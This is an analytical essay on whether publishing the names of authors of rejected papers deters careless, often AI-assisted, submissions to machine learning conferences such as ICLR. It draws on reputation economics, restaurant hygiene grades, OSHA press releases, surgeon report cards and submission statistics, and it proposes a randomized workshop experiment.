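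Ely and colleagues show that the full collapse requires fairly specific conditions. Customers must be able to stay away, and anything that would attract them must have some chance of looking like the work of a crook. Telling customers how earlier repairs turned out solves the problem only if the information is perfectly accurate. The problem disappears if customers can observe exactly what the mechanic did, or if the mechanic can do something attractive that a crook never would, such as giving customers enough money. It also disappears if customers think the mechanic is likely enough to be someone who always makes the correct repair.

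Most readers of a public record know more than the motorists because they can read the paper and its reviews. A bare list of rejections beside each author's name is much closer to the mechanic's record. Reviews are imperfect evidence too, so publishing them should reduce the problem but not remove it. Authors could also try to prove their care by releasing code, data and a log of the work, but this helps only if a careless author's agent can't produce equally convincing ones.

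Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-term objectives. A department that may employ a researcher for decades is closer to that case than a stranger who looks up one paper, and it has more reason to find out what happened.

Deleting rejections after a fixed period, say five years, might not solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines the mechanic's problem when customers see only recent repairs. If they see far back, the reputation problem remains, because a bad sign keeps customers away and their absence then keeps others away. If they see only a short way back, they never learn enough to change their decisions, so the record is harmless but useless. No fixed period in between gives customers useful information without also tempting the mechanic to make the wrong repair.

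### Co-authors and laboratories

Most papers have several authors, and readers usually can't tell which of them failed to check the references, so a public rejection would affect them all. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, studies groups whose members' conduct is only partly visible to outsiders. When outsiders can see a little of a member's conduct, they use both the individual's record and the group's. They would have no reason to judge people by their group if they could see everything, and members would have no reason to protect the group's reputation if outsiders could see nothing.

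Tirole's model contains people who never cheat, people who always cheat, and opportunists who do whatever benefits them. Suppose 40% are honest, 20% are dishonest and 40% are opportunists, and cheats have a 50% chance of keeping a clean record. If the opportunists behave well, 89% of people with clean records are trustworthy. If they cheat, only 57% are. A partner who wants 70% confidence would therefore trust a clean record only if opportunists behave well. Where nobody trusts a clean record, opportunists gain nothing by keeping one. The same community can therefore remain in either situation, with opportunists behaving well or cheating.

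A short burst of cheating can move a group from the good situation to the bad one. People whose records are already damaged have less to lose by cheating again. Outsiders can't easily tell newcomers from these people, so newcomers face suspicion for years however they behave, and some decide that honesty isn't worth it. In Tirole's example, the group stays corrupt long after the original offenders have left, and a brief crackdown doesn't fix it. He doesn't prove that groups generally decline faster than they recover. Still, if a wave of careless AI papers made readers distrust authors without a university affiliation, the distrust might well outlast the wave, and publishing rejections for a single year would probably not undo it.

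A version of the model that describes firms is more encouraging. Someone who buys a badly made car doesn't know which worker was responsible, but the manufacturer may know and can dismiss that worker. The head of a laboratory is in a similar position to the manufacturer. A professor whose name is on a student's paper can ask to see the data, open a few of the references, and refuse to submit until the student can explain the results. Public rejections give the professor a stronger reason to do this. If the student's *R* is 5 but the professor's is 80, the professor may stop a careless paper from being submitted. The checking would also move from volunteers to people who already know the project.

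This works only if the professor follows the work. Tirole notes that if a firm couldn't observe its own workers, they would have no incentive to protect its name, and a professor who signs thirty papers a year without reading them is much like that firm. A cautious professor might also refuse to sign a student's risky but careful paper, or avoid taking on students who seem likely to fail. Single-author papers, which have multiplied at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, have no co-author to check them.

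### When public rejections become common

These effects depend on somebody noticing the rejection. About 14,000 of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 were not accepted, and few people will browse through that many. If every large conference published its rejections, each one would probably receive less attention. Fourie cites Lusher, Yang and Carrell, who found that economics working papers get fewer downloads, and later fewer citations, when more of them come out in the same week. Rejected papers probably attract less interest than working papers to begin with, because fewer people would want to use them.

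Suppose that readers look at a fixed number of rejections each year and the number of public rejections quadruples. The chance *a* that someone notices a particular rejection then falls from 0.2 to 0.05. For the careless author with a reputation to lose, the expected result of submitting rises from −11.2 to 0.2, so the author starts submitting again. This adds to the rejections and lowers *a* further. Tirole describes a theory of crime by Sah with the same logic. If the police budget doesn't grow with the number of criminals, each additional criminal makes the police less likely to catch the others, which encourages more crime.

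But some readers, such as hiring committees, want to know about one person, and how many other people a conference rejected makes no difference to them. At present, a committee would have to search each venue separately, which few have time to do for every applicant. A search tool that gathered a person's submissions from all venues, or an AI system that summarised them, could make such checks routine. The table shows the expected gain from submitting at different levels of attention, where 0.8 means that most people who matter use such a tool.

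| Author | Rejections private | *a* = 0.05 | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, no name to lose (*R* = 5) | 4 | 3.8 | 3.05 | 0.2 |
| Careless, name to lose (*R* = 80) | 4 | 0.2 | −11.2 | −56.8 |
| Careful student, readers can't tell (*R* = 80) | 10 | 7.2 | −1.2 | −34.8 |
| Careful student, readers can mostly tell (*R* = 20) | 10 | 9.3 | 7.2 | −1.2 |

Better search would again deter careless authors who have reputations, but it would also make mistakes about careful authors more harmful. When *a* is 0.8, the student stops submitting even if readers can mostly tell that the work was careful, while the careless author with no reputation to lose still submits.

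The tool would also affect *R*, depending on what it reported. A researcher whose papers each have a 30% chance of acceptance should expect about seven rejections from ten submissions, so a summary that only counted rejections would make a productive and careful person look bad. A summary based on the reviews could report that reviewers found invented references in three of someone's papers, or that they found the experiments sound but the result too minor for the conference.

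## What happened when other fields published poor results by name?

Economists have studied what happened when governments published the failings of restaurants, employers and surgeons, when buyers complained publicly about online sellers, and when journals retracted scientific papers. These cases show when publicity made people more careful and when it made them avoid difficult work instead, though none of them involved rejected papers.

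### Restaurants and employers

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. Inspectors already scored every restaurant out of 100, taking off, for example, 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for evidence of cockroaches. From January 1998, they also issued a card for the window showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, or the score itself for anything lower.

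Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* compared inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of restaurant grade cards. Where display was compulsory, inspection scores rose by 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant), rose by only 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Restaurants therefore had a financial reason to improve.

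But scores could also have risen because inspectors became more generous once a low grade could cost a restaurant customers. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited Jin and Leslie's result in 61% of the debates they identified.

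Ho and colleagues found that the data don't support this result. A large salmonella outbreak hit southern California in the years before the cards, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. They applied the original method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found nearly the same "effect". In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that the decline is still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That might explain some of the later decline, but it can't explain a fall that began about four years before the first card.

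Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the cards, but little that food became safer. Scores alone can also be unreliable. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York. Conference review scores might likewise rise without any improvement in the papers if reviewers knew that a harsh review would stay on an author's record for years.

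Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Their scores still rose by 3.9%, although Jin and Leslie warn that the restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. The result may not carry over to the opt-in records at NeurIPS and ICML, because a diner who knows that every restaurant receives a card can notice when one is missing from the window, while nobody can notice that an author has kept a rejected paper private.

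Workplace safety provides stronger evidence that publicity can make people more careful. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces each year. In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. It didn't announce the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer with a $41,000 penalty had probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but was far more likely to be named in a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this comparison to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the inspection itself.

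After an OSHA press release, other facilities in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The effect was smaller further away, but Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reports that it extended up to 50 kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release.

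Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) explains where this number comes from. In the three years after a press release, OSHA made about 311 inspections of similar facilities within 50 kilometres, and a typical release reduced violations by 30%. Earlier research found that inspecting a facility directly reduces its later violations by 48%. One release therefore had the same effect as about 194 inspections (311 × 0.30 / 0.48, using these rounded figures). The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40.

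Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. Comparing employers on either side of the cutoff largely answers this, because the other influences should be similar on both sides. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with a hundred minor violations might never reach the cutoff. This objection is harder to answer, and it applies to research too. A venue that named only authors who invented references would miss someone who submitted twenty unchecked papers whose references were real.

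The improvement also depended on who could use the information. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), employers improved where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. This is probably because bad publicity helps workers make demands, and unions help them press those demands. Customers can react too. Starbucks stopped buying from one flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the company's violations. Some employers may have improved because they thought OSHA was becoming stricter, but that wouldn't easily explain why union strength mattered.

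This is the most encouraging case for supporters of publicity, because naming one employer improved the behaviour of many others. However, OSHA named only the worst offenders, and only for violations its inspectors had documented. Publishing every rejection would name thousands of people at once, most of them for something much less serious.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors can see signs of risk that don't appear in the data. A surgeon could therefore get a better rating by operating more skilfully or by turning away patients who seemed likely to die.

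To find out which happened, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can decline them, but heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit. After the report cards appeared, the average severity of bypass patients' illness, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, fell by 3.7% to 5.3% in the two states relative to other states. Heart attack patients did not become healthier in the same way, which suggests that surgeons were selecting their patients. In an earlier survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

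This harmed sicker patients. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. More of them also had another heart attack. Deaths in this group rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them, and hospital spending increased. One benefit of the report cards was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues conclude that patients were still worse off overall, at least in the short run.

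The published death rates nevertheless improved. Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point when they looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had done. The earlier researchers had credited the report cards with improving care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to healthier patients having the surgery.

A conference could make the same mistake. If publicity led careful researchers to withhold their riskier papers, the average submission might look better, but the organisers would have no record of the withheld papers, which they would need to know what they had lost.

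The surgeons behaved like the mechanic in Ely and Välimäki's story, who avoids necessary repairs that would make him look bad. Researchers often know better than anyone else that an ambitious project is likely to fail, just as surgeons know which patients are likely to die. The harm would probably be smaller in research, because an author who avoids one conference can still post a preprint or submit to a venue that keeps rejections private. The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and surgeons may have responded later by improving their skills.

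Dranove and colleagues suggest that future report cards could cover everyone with a particular illness, not just those who have an operation. Turning a patient away would then do less to improve a hospital's figures. A conference can't do the equivalent, because it doesn't know about papers that nobody submits. But it could limit what it publishes to faults unrelated to the project's difficulty. For example, an ambitious experiment is more likely to fail than a safe one, but it gives researchers no more reason to invent a reference.

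### After the first bad mark

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked sellers on eBay, where buyers leave public feedback. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% a week afterwards. If these rates continued for four weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would end up with about 72 instead of 122.

Later negative ratings had much less effect and arrived 25% faster than the first. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain this with a model in which sellers try less hard once their reputation has suffered. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay. Sellers received more negative feedback than usual just before leaving, perhaps because they no longer cared what buyers thought. Based on the model, some may have come back under a new identity, the problem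 that Friedman and Resnick describe.

If authors behave similarly, publicity may deter an author's first careless submission much more than their eleventh. A long public record would still help readers identify people who repeatedly submit poor work, but it might not make those people stop.

However, the first rejection would probably hurt an author less than the first complaint hurts a seller. A buyer on eBay can often find the same item from someone else, so even a small doubt is a reason to switch. Most sellers also hope to avoid complaints entirely, whereas even good researchers expect some rejections.

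Retractions are closer to the proposal because they involve scientists and their papers. A journal retracts a paper when it can no longer stand behind the findings, whether because of misconduct or an honest mistake. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay et al., 2017) compared researchers who had a paper retracted with similar researchers who did not. Citations to the first group's earlier papers fell by about 10%, as if readers had decided that those papers were mediocre all along. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but the study found no evidence of a difference when it was for an honest mistake.

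The result for misconduct may seem surprising, since an ordinary rejection should harm a newcomer more than a well-known researcher. The two cases could differ because the evidence in them differs in strength.

Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the well-known researcher is careful and 50% confident that the newcomer is. The reader then learns of a confirmed invented reference in a paper by each, an error 20 times as likely from a careless author as from a careful one. The reader's confidence falls by 59 percentage points to 31% for the well-known researcher, and by 45 points to about 5% for the newcomer. The newcomer's drop is smaller because the newcomer had less trust to lose.

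If readers reason like this, publishing ordinary rejections mostly damages the reputations of newcomers, while publishing confirmed fabrication does more damage to the reputations of established researchers. Newcomers could still suffer at least as much in practice, because a student whom nobody trusts may never get a job, while a professor whose earlier papers lose a tenth of their citations usually keeps theirs. The retraction study can't measure this, because it follows faculty members who already had papers for others to cite.

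A retraction should also do more harm than a rejection for the same fault. Other scientists may have relied on a retracted paper for years, whereas a rejected one has usually wasted only a few reviewers' time.

### How rejected papers compare

The table compares these records with a public record of rejected papers.

| Public record | What it establishes | Can the person or business start again? | Who can act on it? |
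|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | Faults that an inspector found | With difficulty | Customers |
| OSHA press release | Violations that an inspector documented | With difficulty | Workers, unions and business customers |
| Surgeon's death rate | Bad outcomes, which may not be anyone's fault | With difficulty | Patients and their doctors |
| eBay feedback | A buyer's complaint | Fairly easily | Buyers |
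| Retraction | Error or misconduct in a published paper | Not under the same name | Other scientists |
| Rejected paper | That the venue did not accept it | Newcomers can leave at little cost | Employers and co-authors, if they look |

Publicity worked best when it exposed a specific, verified fault. Employers near a named violator could see what OSHA objected to and correct it in their own workplaces. A surgeon's death rate can be accurate without showing that the surgeon did anything wrong, so publishing death rates gave surgeons a reason to avoid risky patients as well as to operate better. Unverified complaints still hurt sellers on eBay, so publicity can have a strong effect even when it is unfair.

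Most rejections resemble the death rates, because a conference may reject a careful paper. Published reviews help only if the reviewers looked for carelessness and said clearly when they found it. An invented reference is much more like a safety violation. A program can search for invented references, but a person would still need to confirm each one, because automated checks make mistakes.

The record also has to stay attached to whoever is responsible. A restaurant can't easily leave its neighbourhood, and a surgeon can't practise under a new name. Established researchers are in much the same position, but a bad record matters less to someone who wants a single publication before leaving research, just as it matters less to an eBay seller who plans to close the account.

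Finally, someone has to see the record and be able to act on it. Customers in Los Angeles saw the grade on the way into the restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp to display hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions at restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another. Simply making information public therefore has less effect than showing it to people when they are choosing.

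ICLR's rejected papers are public, but an employer has to look for them. Even an employer who finds one may not know whether it matters. The response to OSHA's press releases was weak in areas without strong unions, which suggests that attention isn't enough if the people who notice have little power over whoever is named. A laboratory head can refuse to submit a student's next paper, and a department can decline to hire the student. Nobody has that kind of power over an author who works alone and doesn't want a research job.

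If a venue followed OSHA's example and published only confirmed fabrications, readers could find the serious cases without searching through thousands of ordinary rejections, and the venue could report each case to the authors' institutions. That would still do little about authors who have no institution.

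## Has publishing rejected papers reduced careless submissions?

ICLR has named the people who wrote its rejected papers since it began its experiment with open review, but its submissions have grown about fivefold in two years. It received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026. For 2027 it received 60,000, according to STOC, even though it had just limited every author to 20 papers and new authors to one.

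The last figure, 60,000, is less certain than the others because ICLR has not published its own count for 2027. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra gave the same number on October 8 and attached a post in which the AI researcher Denny Zhou wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined (Hiemstra, 2026). Zhou's table ends at 55,972, apparently the running total for 2013 to 2026. Both reports of 60,000 may come from the same source, and the number may include incomplete entries that ICLR leaves out of its official counts. But even if a third of the entries were invalid, the remaining 40,000 would be twice the previous year's total.

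### Growth at other venues

Submissions have also risen quickly at venues that keep rejections private. The table includes two such venues, the theoretical computer science conferences SODA and ITCS. STOC's organisers cite growth at these conferences as a reason for STOC's new rules.

| Venue | Rejected papers public, with names? | Change in submissions |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Yes | 11,603 (2025) to 19,525 (2026), up 68% |
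| ICLR | Yes | 19,525 (2026) to about 60,000 (2027), roughly tripled |
| TMLR | Public, but authors can stay anonymous | About 8 a day (late 2025) to 26 a day (June 2026), roughly tripled |
| NeurIPS | Only if authors opt in | 21,575 (2025) to 30,709 (2026), up 42% |
| AAAI | No | Nearly 29,000 for 2026, about double the year before |
| SODA | No | Up 50% from 2026 to 2027 |
| ITCS | No | Up 66% from 2026 to 2027 |
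| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | No | 320 (2025) to 801 (2026), up 150% in seven months |

The AAAI figure comes from Verma. The TMLR rates are based on how long the journal took to collect 500 submissions, which fell from about 60 days in late 2025 to 19 days by June 2026. The number of single-author papers at TMLR increased 13-fold in a year.

Growth in submissions has accelerated both with and without the publication of rejected papers. NeurIPS submissions grew by an average of 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, based on the totals in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and then by 42% in 2026. ICLR had 1,013 submissions in 2018, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*, so its submissions grew by about 42% a year up to 2025. Much larger increases followed.

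ICLR and TMLR, the two venues that put rejected papers online, grew fastest. Publishing rejected papers probably didn't attract the extra authors. TMLR charges no fees, takes papers all year and accepts sound work of modest significance, so it is an obvious place to send a paper that took little effort. Timing may explain part of ICLR's increase. NeurIPS collects its papers in the spring and ICLR in September, so AI tools had several more months to improve before the ICLR 2027 deadline.

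Growth rates can't reveal a steady deterrent effect. Suppose ICLR's rule keeps away a fifth of the papers it would otherwise receive. Without the rule, ICLR would have had about 15,000 submissions in 2025 instead of 12,000, and 75,000 in 2027 instead of 60,000. Submissions would have grown fivefold either way, even though the rule kept away 15,000 papers in 2027. ICLR has always had the rule, so nobody can compare its submissions before and after.

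The figures do rule out the more ambitious hope that publicity could keep submissions stable while AI makes papers easier to produce. The model of an author's decision shows why. When rejections are public, the careless author with an *R* of 5 submits as soon as the effort of preparing a paper falls below about 4, while the careless author with an *R* of 80 would stay away even if preparing it took no effort. As AI reduces that effort, the new careless submissions should therefore come mostly from people with little reputation to lose.

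Some evidence fits this prediction. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that ACL Rolling Review received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Most authors whose papers came without a reviewer submitted only one paper. ICLR expects a much larger share of papers to have no qualified reviewer among their authors in 2027 than in 2026. But these groups also include honest newcomers to a growing field, and ACL Rolling Review attracts many of them without naming anyone it rejects.

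Some prolific authors don't fit the model well. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026, and many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference's average. Authors this prolific usually belong to large research groups and have reputations to protect, yet they risked many public rejections. They may have expected nobody to count the rejections, or trusted that readers who already respected them would ignore them.

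### What happened to papers at ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 accepted 27% of its submissions and rejected 43% (8,408 papers) after review. Authors withdrew 26%, and the organisers desk-rejected 4%. ICLR's counts add up to 59 more than its total of valid submissions, perhaps because that total leaves out some papers with formatting violations.

ICLR's acceptance rate was 32% in 2025. In 2026 it received 7,922 more papers and accepted 1,653 more, or about 21 extra acceptances for every 100 extra submissions. If its standards stayed the same, the additional papers were weaker on average, but a conference running out of space may become stricter. The average review score fell from 5.12 to 4.21, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, but ICLR had also changed its rating scale, so the scores can't show whether the papers were weaker.

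Within a single year, where scores are easier to compare, accepted papers averaged 5.39, rejected papers 3.96 and withdrawn papers 3.36. Authors therefore seem to have withdrawn mostly after poor reviews. ICLR keeps withdrawn papers in the public record, so they probably withdrew to save time or submit elsewhere sooner.

These outcomes are weak evidence about carelessness, because a selective conference can raise its standards when it receives better papers. NeurIPS, which keeps most rejections private, also accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2026, but publicity could still have kept many bad papers away from ICLR without raising the share it accepted.

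### Papers with placeholder results

Submissions to ICLR 2027 include much clearer cases of carelessness. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions in which authors had left drafting notes. Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, found them with an automated search and checked them by hand, leaving out many ambiguous matches.

About half of the papers have notes describing some of the reported numbers as simulated, predicted, hypothetical or otherwise provisional. One paper has such notes on seven tables, with instructions to replace the numbers with real results before submission. Another contains predicted results for a study with human participants. Several papers have "TBD" where results or settings should be, and one has it in place of the main findings in the abstract.

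A few of the 20 are less serious. One uses "placeholder" for zeros that stand in for margins of error missing from earlier papers, which is harmless if readers understand the notation. Two others have notes explaining what "TBD" means, but Shah couldn't find any TBDs in them. He also warns that the notes don't establish whether the experiments were run, whether the authors used AI, or whether anyone meant to mislead. An author might have inserted the real results and forgotten to delete an old caption. Even so, anyone who read the finished paper carefully should have noticed an instruction to replace its results.

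The search found 20 papers out of 60,000, or one in 3,000, but this doesn't measure how common careless submissions are, because the search could only find authors who left an incriminating note. It would have missed an author who invented the same numbers and deleted the note, or one who never checked an AI agent's code.

Openness did help expose these papers. ICLR makes submissions readable during review, so Shah could search them in October and tell the organisers what he had found. Outsiders couldn't search the rejected papers at NeurIPS in the same way. But the authors didn't check their papers, even though they had submitted to a conference that promised to publish their names.

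Authors' reputations have not yet suffered through ICLR's rule, because the conference hides names until after it announces decisions on December 9, 2026. Some authors may remain anonymous even then, because ICLR's rules don't specify whether it will reveal who wrote desk-rejected papers.

Authors on arXiv have no such delay to protect them, because the site posts papers under their names without peer review. Shah found more than ten papers with similar notes there. One abstract reports that a theorem-proving method succeeded on 100% of the problems in one test, but the caption of the table with that result describes a planning scenario, not measurements. At least two of the papers are second versions, so their authors had another chance to read them after posting the first.

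Publicity can influence only authors who think about it before they submit. Someone who didn't notice "replace before submission" in their tables may not have read the conference's author guide either. Others may know the rule but wrongly believe their paper is fine. For both groups, a larger penalty would help less than a reason to read their paper before submitting it.

The organisers of these venues don't seem to think publicity is enough. ICLR's chairs defended the naming rule for 2027 but also added submission limits. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) cites Shah's discovery in explaining why, from January 2027, the journal will interview some authors before review.

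ICLR has promised to share data on how its new policies turn out, and anyone can analyse its public reviews. The results will be more informative about the submission limits, which are new, than about publicity, which also applied in previous years.

### Signs that exposure deters some authors

The most optimistic account concerns the journals of Copernicus Publications. Ulrich Pöschl, an atmospheric chemist who helped create their public review system, has argued that it discourages authors from submitting deficient manuscripts. Authors have a reason to improve a paper themselves if colleagues will see it before referees have improved it. Pöschl points out that these journals reject a smaller share of papers than comparable journals with private review, while publishing work that other scientists cite often.

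The explanation is plausible, but rejection rates are weak evidence for it. A journal may reject few papers because it receives good ones, because its editors are generous, or because authors get several chances to revise. Journals in the physical sciences also tend to reject fewer papers than those in many other fields, whether or not they publish the rejected ones. Copernicus editors do an initial check before posting papers, so the rate also depends on whether it includes papers that fail this check.

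If a journal receives 100 papers, 20 of them careless, and rejects only those 20, its rejection rate is 20%. If publicity kept 10 of the careless papers away, the journal would reject 10 out of 90, or 11%. But the rate would also fall, to 10%, if all 100 papers arrived and the editors let half of the careless ones through. High citation counts make lax editing a less likely explanation, but they mostly reflect a journal's best papers and can't show how many careless ones it received.

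ICLR also names authors when it rejects their papers, but it accepts only about 27% of submissions. The gap between its acceptance rate and that of Copernicus reflects how selective each wants to be more than how careful their authors are. A better test would compare the quality of manuscripts when first submitted to similar journals with and without public discussion.

Publicity may still deter careless submissions better at the Copernicus journals than at ICLR. Authors' names appear from the start, and many readers work in the same small specialities. In the model's terms, both the chance that someone important notices a bad paper and the resulting harm to its authors are probably higher than at a conference with 60,000 submissions. But Pöschl made his argument long before language models could write a paper, when even a careless manuscript took considerable work. The Copernicus experience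 therefore can't show how authors respond to publicity when a manuscript takes almost no work.

More recent evidence comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, where nearly all the authors refused to let the chairs print their AI-heavy abstracts. They must have expected exposure to harm their reputations or at least embarrass them.

But they had strong reasons to refuse. Being shown as an example of heavy AI writing is more humiliating than having one public rejection among thousands. They also lost nothing by refusing, whereas an author who avoids a venue that publishes rejections gives up a chance of acceptance. In the model, any expected loss makes an author refuse the chairs' request, but it takes a loss of about 4.2 to stop a careless author from submitting.

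The authors also made the two decisions at different times. They submitted their papers expecting rejections to stay private, and they refused after learning that a detector had flagged their abstracts. An author who is confident before submission may not think about how a bad result would look. The refusals show that people dislike this kind of exposure once they face it, but they don't show that people would have anticipated it and checked their papers before submitting.

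In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid venues that publish rejected papers, which comes closer to measuring a decision made before submission. The survey doesn't show whether the papers they withheld were careless. If careful authors withheld most of them, publishing rejected papers could reduce submissions while lowering the average quality of the papers still submitted.

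### Papers that moved between venues

Growth in submissions at one venue partly reflects rejections at others, because authors resubmit rejected papers. NeurIPS rejected roughly 23,000 papers in 2026, which could then be submitted to ICLR. Even if all of them had been, ICLR would still have received about 37,000 others, nearly twice its total for the previous year, so resubmissions from NeurIPS can't explain the whole increase.

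Rules at other venues may have contributed too. On September 11, two weeks before ICLR's deadline, ACL Rolling Review announced that papers without a qualified reviewer to support them would enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity. Some authors may have chosen ICLR instead because they preferred a guaranteed review, even with a public rejection, to the risk of no review.

Total demand for places to publish has also grown. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. ICLR's fivefold increase over two years is much larger, but arXiv covers many fields where AI tools may have spread more slowly. Comparing machine learning papers alone would be fairer, though it still wouldn't show how many papers ICLR would have received without its naming rule.

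STOC's first year with public submissions won't answer the question either. The conference received about 800 papers in both 2025 and 2026, and its organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027. But as well as naming authors and posting submissions, they are introducing a limit of five papers per author and a compulsory video. If fewer papers arrive than expected, nobody will know which change was responsible.

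### How to test the effect

A fair test would change only the publicity rule. For example, a conference could recruit willing workshops and randomly choose half to publish all submissions by name after review, while the rest would reveal only accepted papers. Every workshop would need to announce its rule before authors decided whether to submit. Randomly choosing among papers already submitted would be useless, because the authors would have made their decisions under the same conditions.

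Large conferences can run experiments of this kind. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to different rules on using LLMs, and Dudík reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on paper scores or decisions. But many reviewers ignored the rules. Among those allowed limited help from an LLM, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use. Authors couldn't ignore a rule that rejected papers are made public, since the venue does the publishing, but they could submit somewhere else.

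Such movement could make publicity look more effective than it is. Suppose the public and private groups of workshops would each normally receive 100 careless papers, and 20 move from the public group to the private one. The groups then receive 80 and 120, and the difference of 40 looks like an effect of publicity even though the total hasn't changed. Pairing workshops on unrelated topics would make it harder for authors to switch. OpenReview profiles could also show whether people who avoided one workshop submitted to another.

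Assessors who don't know which rule applied should judge a random sample of papers from each group. They could look for invented references, leftover placeholders and reported results that the authors' code doesn't produce. Acceptance rates would be a poor substitute because they depend on novelty as well as care.

The organisers would have to report the number of careless papers as well as their share. If a group of workshops would normally receive 1,000 papers, 100 of them careless, and publicity deterred 20 careless papers and 200 careful ones, the careless share would rise from 10% to 10.3%. Reviewers would have fewer careless papers to read, but the workshops would lose ten careful papers for every careless one.

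The test would need to be large. Suppose that publicity reduces the careless share from 10% to 8%, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If each paper is independent of the others, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two products measure how much the results vary by luck, and the denominator is the square of the difference the test has to detect.

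Papers at the same workshop aren't independent, because they share a topic, a deadline and a community of authors. This multiplies the number required by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of papers per workshop and *ρ* measures how similar papers at the same workshop are in carelessness. A *ρ* of 0 means papers at the same workshop are no more alike than papers from different workshops, and a *ρ* of 1 means a workshop's papers are either all careless or all careful. The table assumes 100 papers per workshop.

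| Fall in careless share | Papers per group if independent | Workshops per group, *ρ* = 0.01 | Workshops per group, *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 64 | 191 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 9 | 26 |

A large conference hosts a few dozen workshops. That is enough to detect a halving of carelessness due to publicity, at least if *ρ* is small, but not a reduction of a fifth. Data from each workshop's previous edition would help, because the organisers could adjust for some of the existing differences between workshops. Two large tracks, one with publicity and one without, would not be enough, however many papers they received, because any difference could reflect their topics.

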